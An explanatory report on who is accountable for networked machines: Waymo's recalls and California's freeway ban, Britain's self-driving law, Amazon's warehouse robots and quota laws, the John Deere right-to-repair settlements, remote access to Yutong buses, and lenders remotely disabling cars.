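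When a car is unsure what to do, an assistant can suggest a path or a lane, and the car's software does the driving. This remote assistance differs from the teleoperation that some home robots rely on. After a collision, a separate team based in the United States coordinates with emergency services. Markey objected that people with safety-critical jobs might have to step in within a split second from the other side of the world. If Waymo's description is accurate, the assistants cannot take over the driving in a split second, wherever they are. The more serious concern is that an assistant may give the car bad advice.

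*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) describes at least one case in which a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, misidentified a school bus and a Waymo then broke the law. Drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The assistant is a good candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone, because one identifiable person gave the wrong answer, whereas many people built the software that needed help. Wilson writes that Waymo has not disclosed detailed procedures for dealing with its assistants' mistakes. California now sets training and qualification standards for remote staff, which should help, but the state cannot easily question a worker in Manila.

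The Michigan mistake was part of a larger problem, because Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The company sent its fleet a software update in November 2025 and in December recalled 3,067 cars, none of which had to go to a garage. Wilson reports 19 violations in Austin after the update, but that number is probably too high. The school district appears to have used it for the whole school year up to then, with only some of the incidents after the update. Those later incidents still show that the fix had not fully worked.

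NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall removed the danger. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. It also argues that the recall process does not suit software that a company improves continuously. The argument has some merit, since "recall" now covers both repairs at a dealer and overnight software updates. But in either case, it makes sense for NHTSA to demand proof that the danger is gone.

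Officials in Austin also asked Waymo not to operate near schools while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. The company may have had good reasons, but it still decided which streets its cars would use at those times, even though the request was modest.

### One fault in every car

Because Waymo's cars share software, its recalls tend to cover thousands of them at once. The counts below come from Wilson, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

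| Recall | Cars | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update the month before |
| May 2026 | More than 3,000 | Driving into standing water | Service paused in parts of Georgia and Texas |
| June 2026 | Nearly 3,900 | Missing ramp closures and construction zones | Freeway rides paused while Waymo worked on the software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Freeway rides withdrawn, lasting fix pending |
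| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Software fix before the recall notice |

The last row shows the advantage of central control. Waymo had apparently corrected every car before it filed the recall paperwork, while owners of ordinary cars often ignore recall letters for years.

The freeway problem shows that an update sent to every car can also fail in every car. After its cars drove into construction zones in the spring, Waymo paused freeway rides, issued the June recall and later resumed them. Rivers reports that Waymo's November recall documents list eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times'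 *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9.

California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 and announced the ban on November 17. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the DMV said the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures. Waymo said the construction zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. The ban lasts until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, and until then it can test on freeways only with a specialist behind the wheel.

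*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority in those cities, yet within days of its order Waymo had changed how its fleet drove nationwide. An agency probably could not get thousands of human drivers to change a habit that quickly.

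The order is strong evidence that a regulator can hold the company behind a networked fleet accountable, but it is not evidence about individual accountability. Because the sanction applies to Waymo's permit, the DMV does not need to find out who decided the cars were ready to return to the freeways after the spring incidents.

California's permit system also affects people who buy their own driverless cars. A maker must not let a customer's car drive itself on public roads until the customer has installed the available safety updates. The maker must also explain to buyers that the self-driving feature depends on the maker keeping a valid permit. Both rules make sense for safety, but they mean the state now requires companies to keep control over cars they have sold.

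### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to November 19, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). This count is not adjusted for miles driven, and it includes crashes that other drivers caused. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

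Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers in a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covered 56.7 million miles that the cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than the human benchmark for the same areas. That estimate has a wide margin of error because serious crashes are rare, but injury crashes of all kinds were also much less frequent.

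The researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The crash data came from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and the human benchmark came from police records, adjusted for the many minor crashes that people don't report. Rivers notes that Waymo has since claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims. That study is somewhat more independent because its human baseline came from Swiss Re, though Waymo employees co-wrote it.

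A legal duty to report crashes is a reasonable safeguard against cherry-picking, but Cruise violated that duty. California now requires companies to report their miles every quarter, which should make it easier for outsiders to check crash rates if the DMV publishes the figures.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do, which is a strong argument for allowing them. It does not undermine the freeway ban, because Kusano and colleagues compared driving on surface streets, and Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until later in 2025. An average injury rate also doesn't show whether many cars fail at once. When the power went out in San Francisco, many of Waymo's cars stopped at the same time, which would not happen with a thousand tired or careless human drivers.

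### Britain's authorized companies

California built its system around permits and later had to work out how to handle traffic violations, while Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible from the start. The government can authorize a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring, at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. The Act calls the responsible company the "authorized self-driving entity".

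The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself, such as for speeding or running a red light. The user must still insure the car, make sure children wear seat belts, and take over if the car gives enough warning. After that warning period, the user is legally the driver again. If a taxi has no one on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

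The immunity is narrow and would not have protected Vasquez, whose car was an experimental prototype, or McGee, whose Tesla required him to watch the road. It is meant to stop companies from selling a car as self-driving and then blaming the customer for not driving it.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the injured person, who does not have to sue the authorized company. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government can fine the authorized company, order it to fix a problem or withdraw the authorization. Separate inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

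Britain goes further than California in holding individuals accountable. Each company must nominate a person to be responsible for the safety information it gives the government. If that information is false or leaves out something important, both the company and the nominated person can face prosecution, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Meetings like Cruise's could therefore put a named person in court in Britain. But a company might nominate someone junior, who would become another moral crumple zone, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether the nominee has the authority to demand information from the engineers. As of mid-2025, the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so these offences have no track record yet.

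## Amazon's robotic warehouses and control over workers

The people most affected by the machines in an Amazon warehouse are the company's own workers, whereas California's rules for driverless taxis mainly protect people outside the taxi companies, such as pedestrians and ambulance patients. Amazon chooses the robots, writes much of the software, sets the standards and keeps the records of how fast each person worked.

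### How people and machines share the work

Amazon calls a warehouse that packs online orders a fulfillment center. In a conventional one, pickers walk the aisles to take items off the shelves. In a robotic one, low wheeled robots carry the shelves to the picker, who stays at one station. Robert Morua, now a senior operations manager, told GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles a night as a picker.

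The picker follows instructions on a screen, takes the item, scans it and puts it in a container while the robots bring the next shelf. Software chooses where workers store the goods, and Amazon says the software now favors positions between mid-thigh and mid-chest so that people bend and reach less. A newer system, Sequoia, brings containers to a workstation that is also designed to reduce bending and reaching. Robotic arms called Robin sort packages later in the process.

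A picker's scanner records when each item is scanned, and software uses those records to calculate an hourly rate and find gaps between scans. Scheduling software assigns shifts, offers unpaid time off when orders are low and adds compulsory overtime at busy times. None of this requires robots, and pickers in conventional warehouses also carry scanners.

But robots let managers demand a faster pace. Amazon expected workers in traditional warehouses to handle about 100 items an hour and those in robotic ones as many as 400, according to SupplyChainBrain's summary of reporting by the investigative newsroom Reveal. Workers in robotic warehouses repeated the same few arm movements far more often, though their effort did not quadruple, because workers in traditional warehouses spent much of the hour walking.

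### Who sets the pace

In December 2023, France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over how it measured workers. One indicator flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another flagged gaps in scanning of ten minutes or more, and a third recorded gaps of one to ten minutes. The authority objected that workers might have to justify even very short breaks. Amazon called the authority's conclusions factually incorrect and said such systems were standard in the industry.

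In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon described how software at a Baltimore warehouse tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. The warehouse dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon said supervisors could override the software. A picker could therefore work more slowly and risk a warning, and a supervisor could cancel it, but the company set the productivity standard.

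Amazon has said it does not impose quotas, Insurance Journal reported in 2024. It says it judges people over a long period and against their site's performance. But if it compares pickers with their colleagues, a picker's target can rise because the others have sped up, perhaps for fear of the same warning.

It is hard to tell how much of this control comes from the robots, because Amazon's robotic sites differ from its other sites in many ways. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, studied a different American retailer, which uses collaborative robots at some fulfillment centers and conveyors or hand-pulled carts at others. Neither productivity standards nor the speed at which people worked differed significantly across the three types of site.

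Kowalski surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 sites. Workers at robotic sites reported less say over their work, less variety, weaker support from coworkers and less job security than similar workers at cart sites. The differences were small, about 5% to 7% of the full scale on each question, and conveyor sites scored about as badly as robotic ones. Workers who stood at a station while robots brought them shelves were worse off than those who walked alongside a robot.

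These results depend on statistical adjustment. Average job satisfaction was slightly higher at the robotic sites (6.94 out of 10) than at the cart sites (6.84), and robots look worse only after Kowalski accounts for differences such as when each site took the survey. The evidence is tentative because it comes from five or six sites for each technology.

The change in training time matters more for power than the survey scores do. A company trainer told Kowalski that a new picker could work with the robots after an hour of training, while the older methods took several weeks to learn. Pickers who need only an hour's training are easier to replace, so they have less bargaining power even if nobody raises the quota.

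### Robots and injuries

Warehouse work is dangerous with or without robots. The industry's injury rate is twice the private-sector average, according to NELP (2024), a group that campaigns for workers' rights. Amazon has long argued that its robots make the work safer.

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) compared robotic Amazon fulfillment centers with conventional ones. They used data from more than 140 American warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They found 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones at the robotic sites.

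George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) explains that severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, were those that made people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains, often led to lighter duties but no missed days. Based on these percentages, robots would reduce total injuries only at a site that began with nearly two severe injuries for every non-severe one.

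The researchers attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace. The increase was especially sharp around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when orders rose but the robots stayed the same. This suggests that speed contributed, although busy periods also bring longer hours and inexperienced temporary staff. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some said Amazon expected them to pick two or three times as fast.

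However, the study reports associations, and Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses would get robots. Its robotic sites tend to handle small items, while many conventional ones handle bulky goods that are more likely to break a bone. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on what managers do afterward. A strained back counts as non-severe if the manager gives the worker a desk job, but as severe if the manager sends the worker home. If robotic sites offered lighter duties more readily, severe injuries would fall and non-severe ones would rise even if the same number of people got hurt. The holiday peaks are harder to explain this way.

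The same problem helps explain why other injury counts differ. Reveal analyzed internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020). Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to missed days or lighter duties, so its result is compatible with Burtch and colleagues' result. Amazon disputed the definition and said that the recuperation time it grants had inflated the numbers.

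Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both total recordable incidents and lost-time incidents than its other sites. The lower lost-time rate fits the Burtch study. The lower total rate is harder to reconcile with it, and may reflect improvements after 2020 or different kinds of warehouse. Amazon's statement doesn't include the rates or adjust for the goods each site handles, so it is weaker evidence than the study.

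Robots can also cause unusual accidents. In December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to the hospital, one of them in critical condition. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which checks companies' disclosures against recorded AI incidents, found that Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual reports before or after the accident. The omission is unsurprising, since one accident is unlikely to matter financially to a company of Amazon's size, but workers cannot expect to learn about robot accidents from documents written for investors.

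### What regulators have achieved

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for strains and repetitive injuries because Congress repealed one in 2001, so it has to rely on employers' general duty to remove serious hazards. In January 2023, it cited Amazon over warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York. Doug Parker, who led the agency, blamed "processes that are designed for speed", according to WorkCompCentral's *OSHA Hits Amazon With Sweep of Inspections, Citations*.

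Amazon contested the citations, then settled with OSHA in December 2024 for $145,000, about 90% of what the agency had sought. Amazon accepted one citation, for the Illinois site, and OSHA withdrew the other nine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Boost Worker Safety Nationwide to Settle OSHA Cases*. Amazon stressed that the agreement contained no claim of wrongdoing on the withdrawn citations and no order to adopt new safety controls. It also said that its rate of strains, sprains and similar injuries had fallen 27% since 2019.

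The fine is trivial for Amazon, but the settlement imposes nationwide requirements, which ten citations could not have done. Amazon must make someone at each site responsible for ergonomics and meet with OSHA twice a year to review injury trends, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Amazon Will Implement Nationwide Ergonomic Safety Measures Following DOL Settlement* (2024). These site leads carry out corporate guidelines. Unless they can also slow the work down, they may be held responsible for injuries caused by a pace they did not choose.

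OSHA may not be able to check the results well. In a 2024 audit, GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, recommended that OSHA improve how it finds and deals with ergonomic hazards and then evaluate whether warehouse workers are better protected.

A separate investigation could be more serious. Wiessner (2024) reported that federal prosecutors in New York were examining whether Amazon had fraudulently concealed injury rates and safety hazards, and that the settlement did not affect their inquiry. If prosecutors could prove concealment, they could in principle charge whoever was responsible, whereas the OSHA case was against the company alone.

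The Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labor policy, also tried to link injuries to individual executives. In a letter to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, it accused him and his predecessor, Jeff Bezos, of creating a culture that "treats workers as disposable". In December 2024, the committee's majority staff reported that an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, had linked the pace of work to injuries, and that the company had not adopted its recommendations. Amazon replied that a second internal team had found the study's method flawed. The committee can demand answers and publish them, but it cannot fine anyone.

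### What quota laws let workers see

California's AB 701, which took effect in January 2022, regulates the pace of work more directly. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and any penalty for falling short. A quota cannot prevent workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety law.

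Workers who believe a quota has broken these rules can ask for the description again, along with their own speed records for the previous 90 days. The employer has 21 days to respond. If it punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

The law holds the employer responsible, and its definition of "employer" includes a company that controls working conditions but hires through a staffing agency, so a warehouse owner cannot shift responsibility to the agency. But the law does not require the company to identify who set the quota. A picker can find out that the target was 300 items an hour without finding out who chose that number or why.

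In 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands, about $100 each. The commissioner said Amazon had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it has no fixed quotas and evaluates workers against their peers. If that argument succeeded, companies could avoid the notice requirement by replacing fixed quotas with rankings, which workers would find even harder to predict.

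New York's version of the law partly solves this problem by also letting workers request aggregate speed data for similar employees at the same site, which would show a picker whom they were being compared with. Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed quota laws too. These laws generally let employers set high quotas as long as workers can take their breaks and work safely. They are probably most useful to unions and lawyers, who can combine many workers' records and compare them with injury data.

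### Who gains from the robots

Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made the shelf-carrying robots, for $775 million in 2012 and later stopped supplying them to other retailers, taking control of a technology its competitors used. But the advantage did not last. A warehouse company that had relied on Kiva's robots helped start a rival, Locus Robotics, and Kowalski notes that robots like Amazon's now work in other companies' warehouses.

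Economists have more evidence from factories. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. It estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries already there and how quickly those industries adopted robots. Because a local boom could affect both robot adoption and jobs, the paper used robot adoption in European countries to isolate the change due to advancing technology.

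Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that in the United States, one more robot for every thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is roughly three jobs lost per robot. These national figures depend on assumptions about trade between areas, and results differ in other countries. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. Robots may therefore reduce workers' share of the gains without causing lasting unemployment.

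Firooz, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, examined which companies benefit, using data on publicly traded companies in 12 American manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018. Where robot density was one standard deviation higher, the largest 1% of firms had a share of sales about 5 percentage points higher, compared with an average share of 31%. The gap rose to about 9 points when they used European robot adoption to predict American adoption, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done. The largest firms' share of employment hardly changed.

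They argue that using robots involves a large fixed cost, which a big firm can spread over more sales. Big firms are therefore more likely to automate, which cuts their costs and lets them grow further. In their model, a 40% fall in the price of robots explains about half of the rise in sales concentration in American manufacturing. They warn that their regressions are not direct evidence of cause and effect, since some worldwide change could have affected both Europe and the United States. Their sample also leaves out carmaking, one of the heaviest users of robots, because it had too few firms.

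Concentration has some benefits in this model. Large automated firms are more productive, and a small subsidy for robots would make households better off overall. The model also predicts that once robots become cheap enough, medium-sized firms will buy them too and take sales back from the largest firms.

### Why newer robots may be different

These studies measured industrial robots (programmable arms with several joints), mostly in factories. Amazon's wheeled robots do not fit that definition, so the economic evidence does not cover even today's warehouses very well. General-purpose robots could differ even more from the robots studied, because they might do many kinds of work with less custom engineering. Lower setup costs would weaken the mechanism in Firooz and colleagues' model and help smaller firms. But if those firms all rented the same software, some of the power could move to its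 supplier, as Liu argues. There is too little data on general-purpose robots to tell which effect would be larger.

Effects on workers may also be hard to notice. Liu points out that employment statistics show whether people have jobs but not how their tasks, pace or control over their work have changed. If mobile robots took over transport inside a warehouse, its pickers would still be counted as employed, even if they worked much faster than before. Companies could also use recordings of those workers to train the machines that later replace them.

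Amazon's internal plans suggest that automation will eventually affect the number of jobs too. In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033, even as sales doubled. Amazon said that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group. Laws that require notice of mass layoffs would not apply if Amazon simply hired fewer people, and the quota laws protect only people who already have a job.

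## Tractors and buses that their makers control after sale

Amazon owns the robots that its warehouse workers have to keep up with. John Deere, however, has kept some control over the tractors it sells to farmers, and the Chinese manufacturer Yutong has kept some over the buses it sells to transport companies. Deere's control came mainly from the software that mechanics need to repair its equipment, and Yutong's comes from a mobile connection to the bus.

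### How repair software tied farmers to Deere's dealers

A modern combine harvester has computers, called electronic control units, that run the engine and many other functions. When something fails, a mechanic needs software to read the fault code, calibrate the settings or reprogram a unit. A new electronic part may not work until someone "pairs" it with the machine, and after an emissions fault the engine may stay in a restricted "limp mode" until someone resets it. So a farmer can have the right part and know how to fit it, but be unable to finish the repair.

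In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Deere, joined by five states. The FTC said that Deere made the only software capable of every electronic repair on its equipment and gave it only to authorized dealers. Farmers and independent mechanics could get a reduced version. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the FTC alleged that this version could not reprogram control units or open Deere's troubleshooting database. Farmers therefore had to wait for a dealer's technician, sometimes during planting or harvest, when a delay costs them most.

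In its lawsuit, the FTC accused Deere of monopolizing "restricted repairs", those that need the full software. It also alleged that the restrictions steered ordinary repairs and parts sales to the dealers. It cited internal documents as evidence that Deere saw the restrictions as a way to expand its parts business, which brought in a substantial share of its operating profits.

In June 2025, Judge Iain Johnston rejected Deere's argument that it could not monopolize a repair market in which its dealers did the repairs. He reasoned that a company has monopoly power if it can control prices or exclude competitors, and Deere decided who could use the software. He also accepted that farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought a tractor might not foresee the cost over its lifetime. He was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and Deere settled before the allegations went to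 trial.

### The farmers' settlement

Farmers had already sued Deere in 2022. In April 2026 the company agreed to pay $99 million and to provide digital repair tools for ten years (Neeley, 2026, *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M*). The farmers' expert had estimated that Deere's conduct led to overcharges of $190 million to $387.3 million on dealer repairs since January 2018. Their lawyers calculated that the settlement would recover 26% to 53% of those overcharges, compared with 5% to 15% in a typical antitrust settlement.

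Willie Cade, a longtime campaigner for farmers' right to repair, calculated that about $79 million would be left after legal fees. More than 200,000 farmers could share it, so each would get roughly $395. On a 500-acre farm, that is 79 cents an acre for eight years of repairs. Cade said in 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* that the payment was less than the price of one visit from a dealer.

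Both calculations can be right. Even the top of the expert's range is less than $2,000 per farmer, so a complete victory on overcharges would also have been small compared with a farm's other costs. The $395 is an average. Payments depend on how many hours of dealer labor each farmer bought, and they do not cover parts, downtime or lost crops, according to *John Deere's $99 Million Repair Settlement Covers Owners Who Paid Deere Dealers* (Victoria, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of other reports. Farmers must file a claim to be paid, so those who do will probably receive more than Cade's average.

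Cade raised a more serious objection, that claims rely on labor data only Deere holds. In December 2026 Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, asked the court to suspend the settlement deadlines. According to *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026), he said he had checked the records of his own farm and 12 others and found missing invoices, duplicates and repairs charged to farmers after they had sold the machine. If he is right, some farmers will lose money because of mistakes in records they did not keep. The judge had earlier given the settlement preliminary approval and set a final hearing for January 19, 2027.

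### The FTC's order

The FTC and the states settled in July 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had voted against filing the lawsuit in the last days of the Biden administration because he thought it disrupted negotiations, but he supported the settlement. Appointees of both parties have now backed some version of the right to repair, the principle that owners and independent mechanics should be able to get the parts, manuals and tools they need. The terms below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Neeley and 404 Media.

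| | Farmers' settlement | FTC order |
|---|---|---|
| Money for farmers | $99 million before legal fees | None |
| Repair tools | Ten years' access | Ten years' access |
| Price of tools | "Fair and reasonable" | "Fair and reasonable", judged on seven factors |
| Oversight | The court | The court, the FTC and five states, with regular reports from Deere |
| Farmers' right to sue | Given up by those who stay in the settlement | Unaffected |

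The order lists 27 capabilities that Deere must offer to owners and independent mechanics on terms equivalent to its dealers' access. They include reprogramming control units, clearing fault codes, restarting an engine after an emissions shutdown and resetting an electronic lock that prevents a repair. Some, such as offline diagnosis and reprogramming, must be ready by December 31, 2026. Deere must also tell its dealers to promote the tools and not to retaliate against anyone who uses them.

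404 Media called the FTC order far better than the farmers' settlement, partly because it defines fair prices more precisely. In August, Deere and the farmers amended their settlement to define repair resources as the FTC order does, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). That removes much of the difference in the tools covered, but the FTC order still has stronger oversight. Deere had previously made voluntary promises to farm groups, and 404 Media reports that the tools it then offered were often unavailable, inferior or unreasonably expensive.

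The oversight reaches individuals to some extent. The chief executive or another authorized person must verify each compliance report under penalty of perjury, and every director, officer or employee responsible for marketing, selling or supporting repair tools must sign a statement that they have read the order. However, a breach would put the company in contempt of court, and none of these requirements identifies who at Deere decided to withhold the software.

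The order takes full legal effect when the judge signs it. The FTC still listed the case as pending after it announced the settlement, but Deere had agreed to comply in the meantime.

### What Deere keeps

Deere denies wrongdoing and says both settlements fit what it was already doing. Its vice president for customer support, Denver Caldwell, said the April agreement "reaffirms Deere's commitment to customer choice". In July the company called the FTC agreement "good news" for customers, according to MLex's *John Deere lauds agreement with US FTC settling right-to-repair suit* (2026). Deere's main evidence is PRO Service, an online repair tool for owners and independent mechanics. The company launched it before either settlement but while both lawsuits were under way, so the launch is weak evidence of what Deere would have done without the lawsuits.

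The order also leaves Deere in control of the tools. The company keeps its intellectual property and can charge for a license or subscription. The price must take into account what dealers pay and what farmers can afford, but the order sets no maximum. Deere doesn't have to release a future tool until more than half of its American dealer locations have it. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, explained that a tool is past the pilot stage by then. The threshold is sensible, but Deere could still give a new tool to 45% of those locations and leave everyone else waiting. A few models have engines from another manufacturer, which must approve access to some repair functions, and Deere only has to make "reasonable best efforts" to get that approval.

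Few farmers may use the tools at first. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a September report in WIRED that PRO Service had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch. Most farmers don't repair a tractor every day, so more people surely rely on the service, but WIRED's reporter also found that Deere struggled to make customers aware of it. The order requires Deere to write to customers about their options, which should help.

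Under the order, Deere still writes the tractor's software and decides what an update contains and what a fault code will trigger. An owner who reprograms a control unit is installing Deere's code. The order lets owners see their machine's live and stored readings, but European law goes further by giving users a general right to the data that their connected products generate. The order still helps farmers, because they can now ask a competing mechanic to do work that only a dealer could do before.

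### The bus in the mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, wanted to know what the makers of its electric buses could do to them remotely. In 2025 it put two buses, a new Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL, inside a mountain, where it could isolate them from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes two scenarios the company wanted to examine, surveillance through the buses' cameras and outside interference with the bus itself.

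The cameras had no connection to the internet, so Ruter concluded there was no risk that the buses would send images or video to anyone. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, so it was not relevant to the second scenario either.

Ruter found that Yutong had direct digital access to each Yutong bus for updates and diagnostics, and could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over a mobile network, using a Romanian SIM card. Ruter therefore concluded that Yutong could, "in theory", stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found security holes in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, which the provider has since fixed. Those holes might have let a hacker exploit the connection without Yutong's involvement.

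The bus was easier to protect because its systems were not closely integrated. Only one channel connected its critical functions with the outside world, so Ruter could isolate those functions by closing it. Ruter began building firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It also tightened the security requirements for future purchases. Ruter warned that the next generation of buses will be more integrated and harder to secure, and it wants national rules before those buses arrive.

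Inspecting updates would also make it easier to hold someone accountable. If a bus stopped in a tunnel today, an operator might struggle to tell sabotage from a bad update or an ordinary breakdown. A copy of every update would show what the manufacturer had sent, but Ruter's staff would still need the skill to work out what the code does.

### What a bus maker could do and what anyone has done

Ruter did not report that Yutong, or anyone else, had ever stopped a bus remotely. News of the test led other countries to check their own fleets. Britain, which has hundreds of Chinese-made buses, opened an investigation in November 2025 and finished it in January 2026. It agreed with Ruter that the buses could technically be disabled remotely but found no evidence of sabotage, and it did not stop buying or using them, according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a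 Singapore research institute.

Yutong called the findings "technically impossible". It said its update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that it sends updates only with the operator's approval. This doesn't fully answer Ruter's concern about the battery and power supply, because a bus without power cannot move even if nobody has touched its steering or brakes. Ruter's account is more convincing than the manufacturer's general assurance because Ruter examined an actual bus, but its public summary omits the technical details that would settle the dispute.

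Yutong may have power over its customers even without sabotaging their buses. RSIS points out that a hostile state might not need to disable a transport network, because the threat alone could change a government's behavior. The Chinese government partly owns Yutong, which has about 110,000 buses in use around the world. Stopping the buses in one city would badly damage the company's sales everywhere else, so a shutdown seems unlikely in peacetime, but lost sales would be a much weaker deterrent in a war.

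The connection is also optional. Singapore said its twenty Yutong buses have no over-the-air capability, and an authorized person has to plug in a cable to update a public bus there. Updating by cable is more expensive and slower, even for urgent safety fixes, but it limits what a manufacturer can do without the operator's knowledge. Some governments prefer to restrict foreign-made machines, and that debate now extends to robots. But a domestic manufacturer with the same access could also stop the bus.

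### Companies that enforce their own contracts

Car lenders have already used remote access against their customers. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, calls it "remote interference" when a company alters or deactivates a device from a distance, by sending an update or ending a service the device needs. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) focuses mainly on household products, and its leading example is a car that will not start because its driver has missed a payment.

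Repossessing a car used to be expensive, so lenders usually waited until a customer had missed at least two payments in a row. Customers often had time to negotiate, some states required notice, and repossession agents could not legally breach the peace. A starter-interrupt device, which lets a lender remotely prevent a car from starting, removes most of the expense. Some lenders have used it a few days after a missed payment.

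The lender can then enforce its own contract without going to court. It writes the terms, uses the device to monitor the customer, decides whether there has been a breach and imposes the penalty. Crootof expects contracts to become stricter because companies can now enforce terms they once had to ignore. One woman's car loan barred her from driving outside four counties. When she fled her abusive husband and went to a shelter outside that area, the company sent a tow truck for the car. In another case, a company deactivated a customer's internet-connected garage-door opener after he gave it a bad review.

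Mistakes are harder to correct when a lender can disable a car remotely instead of sending a repossession agent. One man alleged that his lender repeatedly shut down his car even though he was up to date with his $362 monthly payments. He had no agent to show his receipts to, and had to start the car with a screwdriver to drive home. Other reports describe parents who could not take a child to the emergency room and lenders disabling cars that were idling at intersections. Most of Crootof's car examples come from a 2014 *New York Times* article, so they show that these things can happen but not how often.

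### Why the company is hard to sue

Suppose a lender disables a car at an intersection and another vehicle hits it. Crootof argues in *Introducing the Internet of Torts* that contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) combine to protect the lender.

The customer has agreed to a contract that mentions remote deactivation and limits the company's liability. A court can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, but courts are much readier to do so for physical injury than for property damage. The contract also undermines a claim that the company wrongfully interfered with the customer's property, because it warned him that the company might deactivate the device. Warranty claims are weak for a different reason: the usual implied warranties are designed for goods, and a connected device is partly a product and partly a service.

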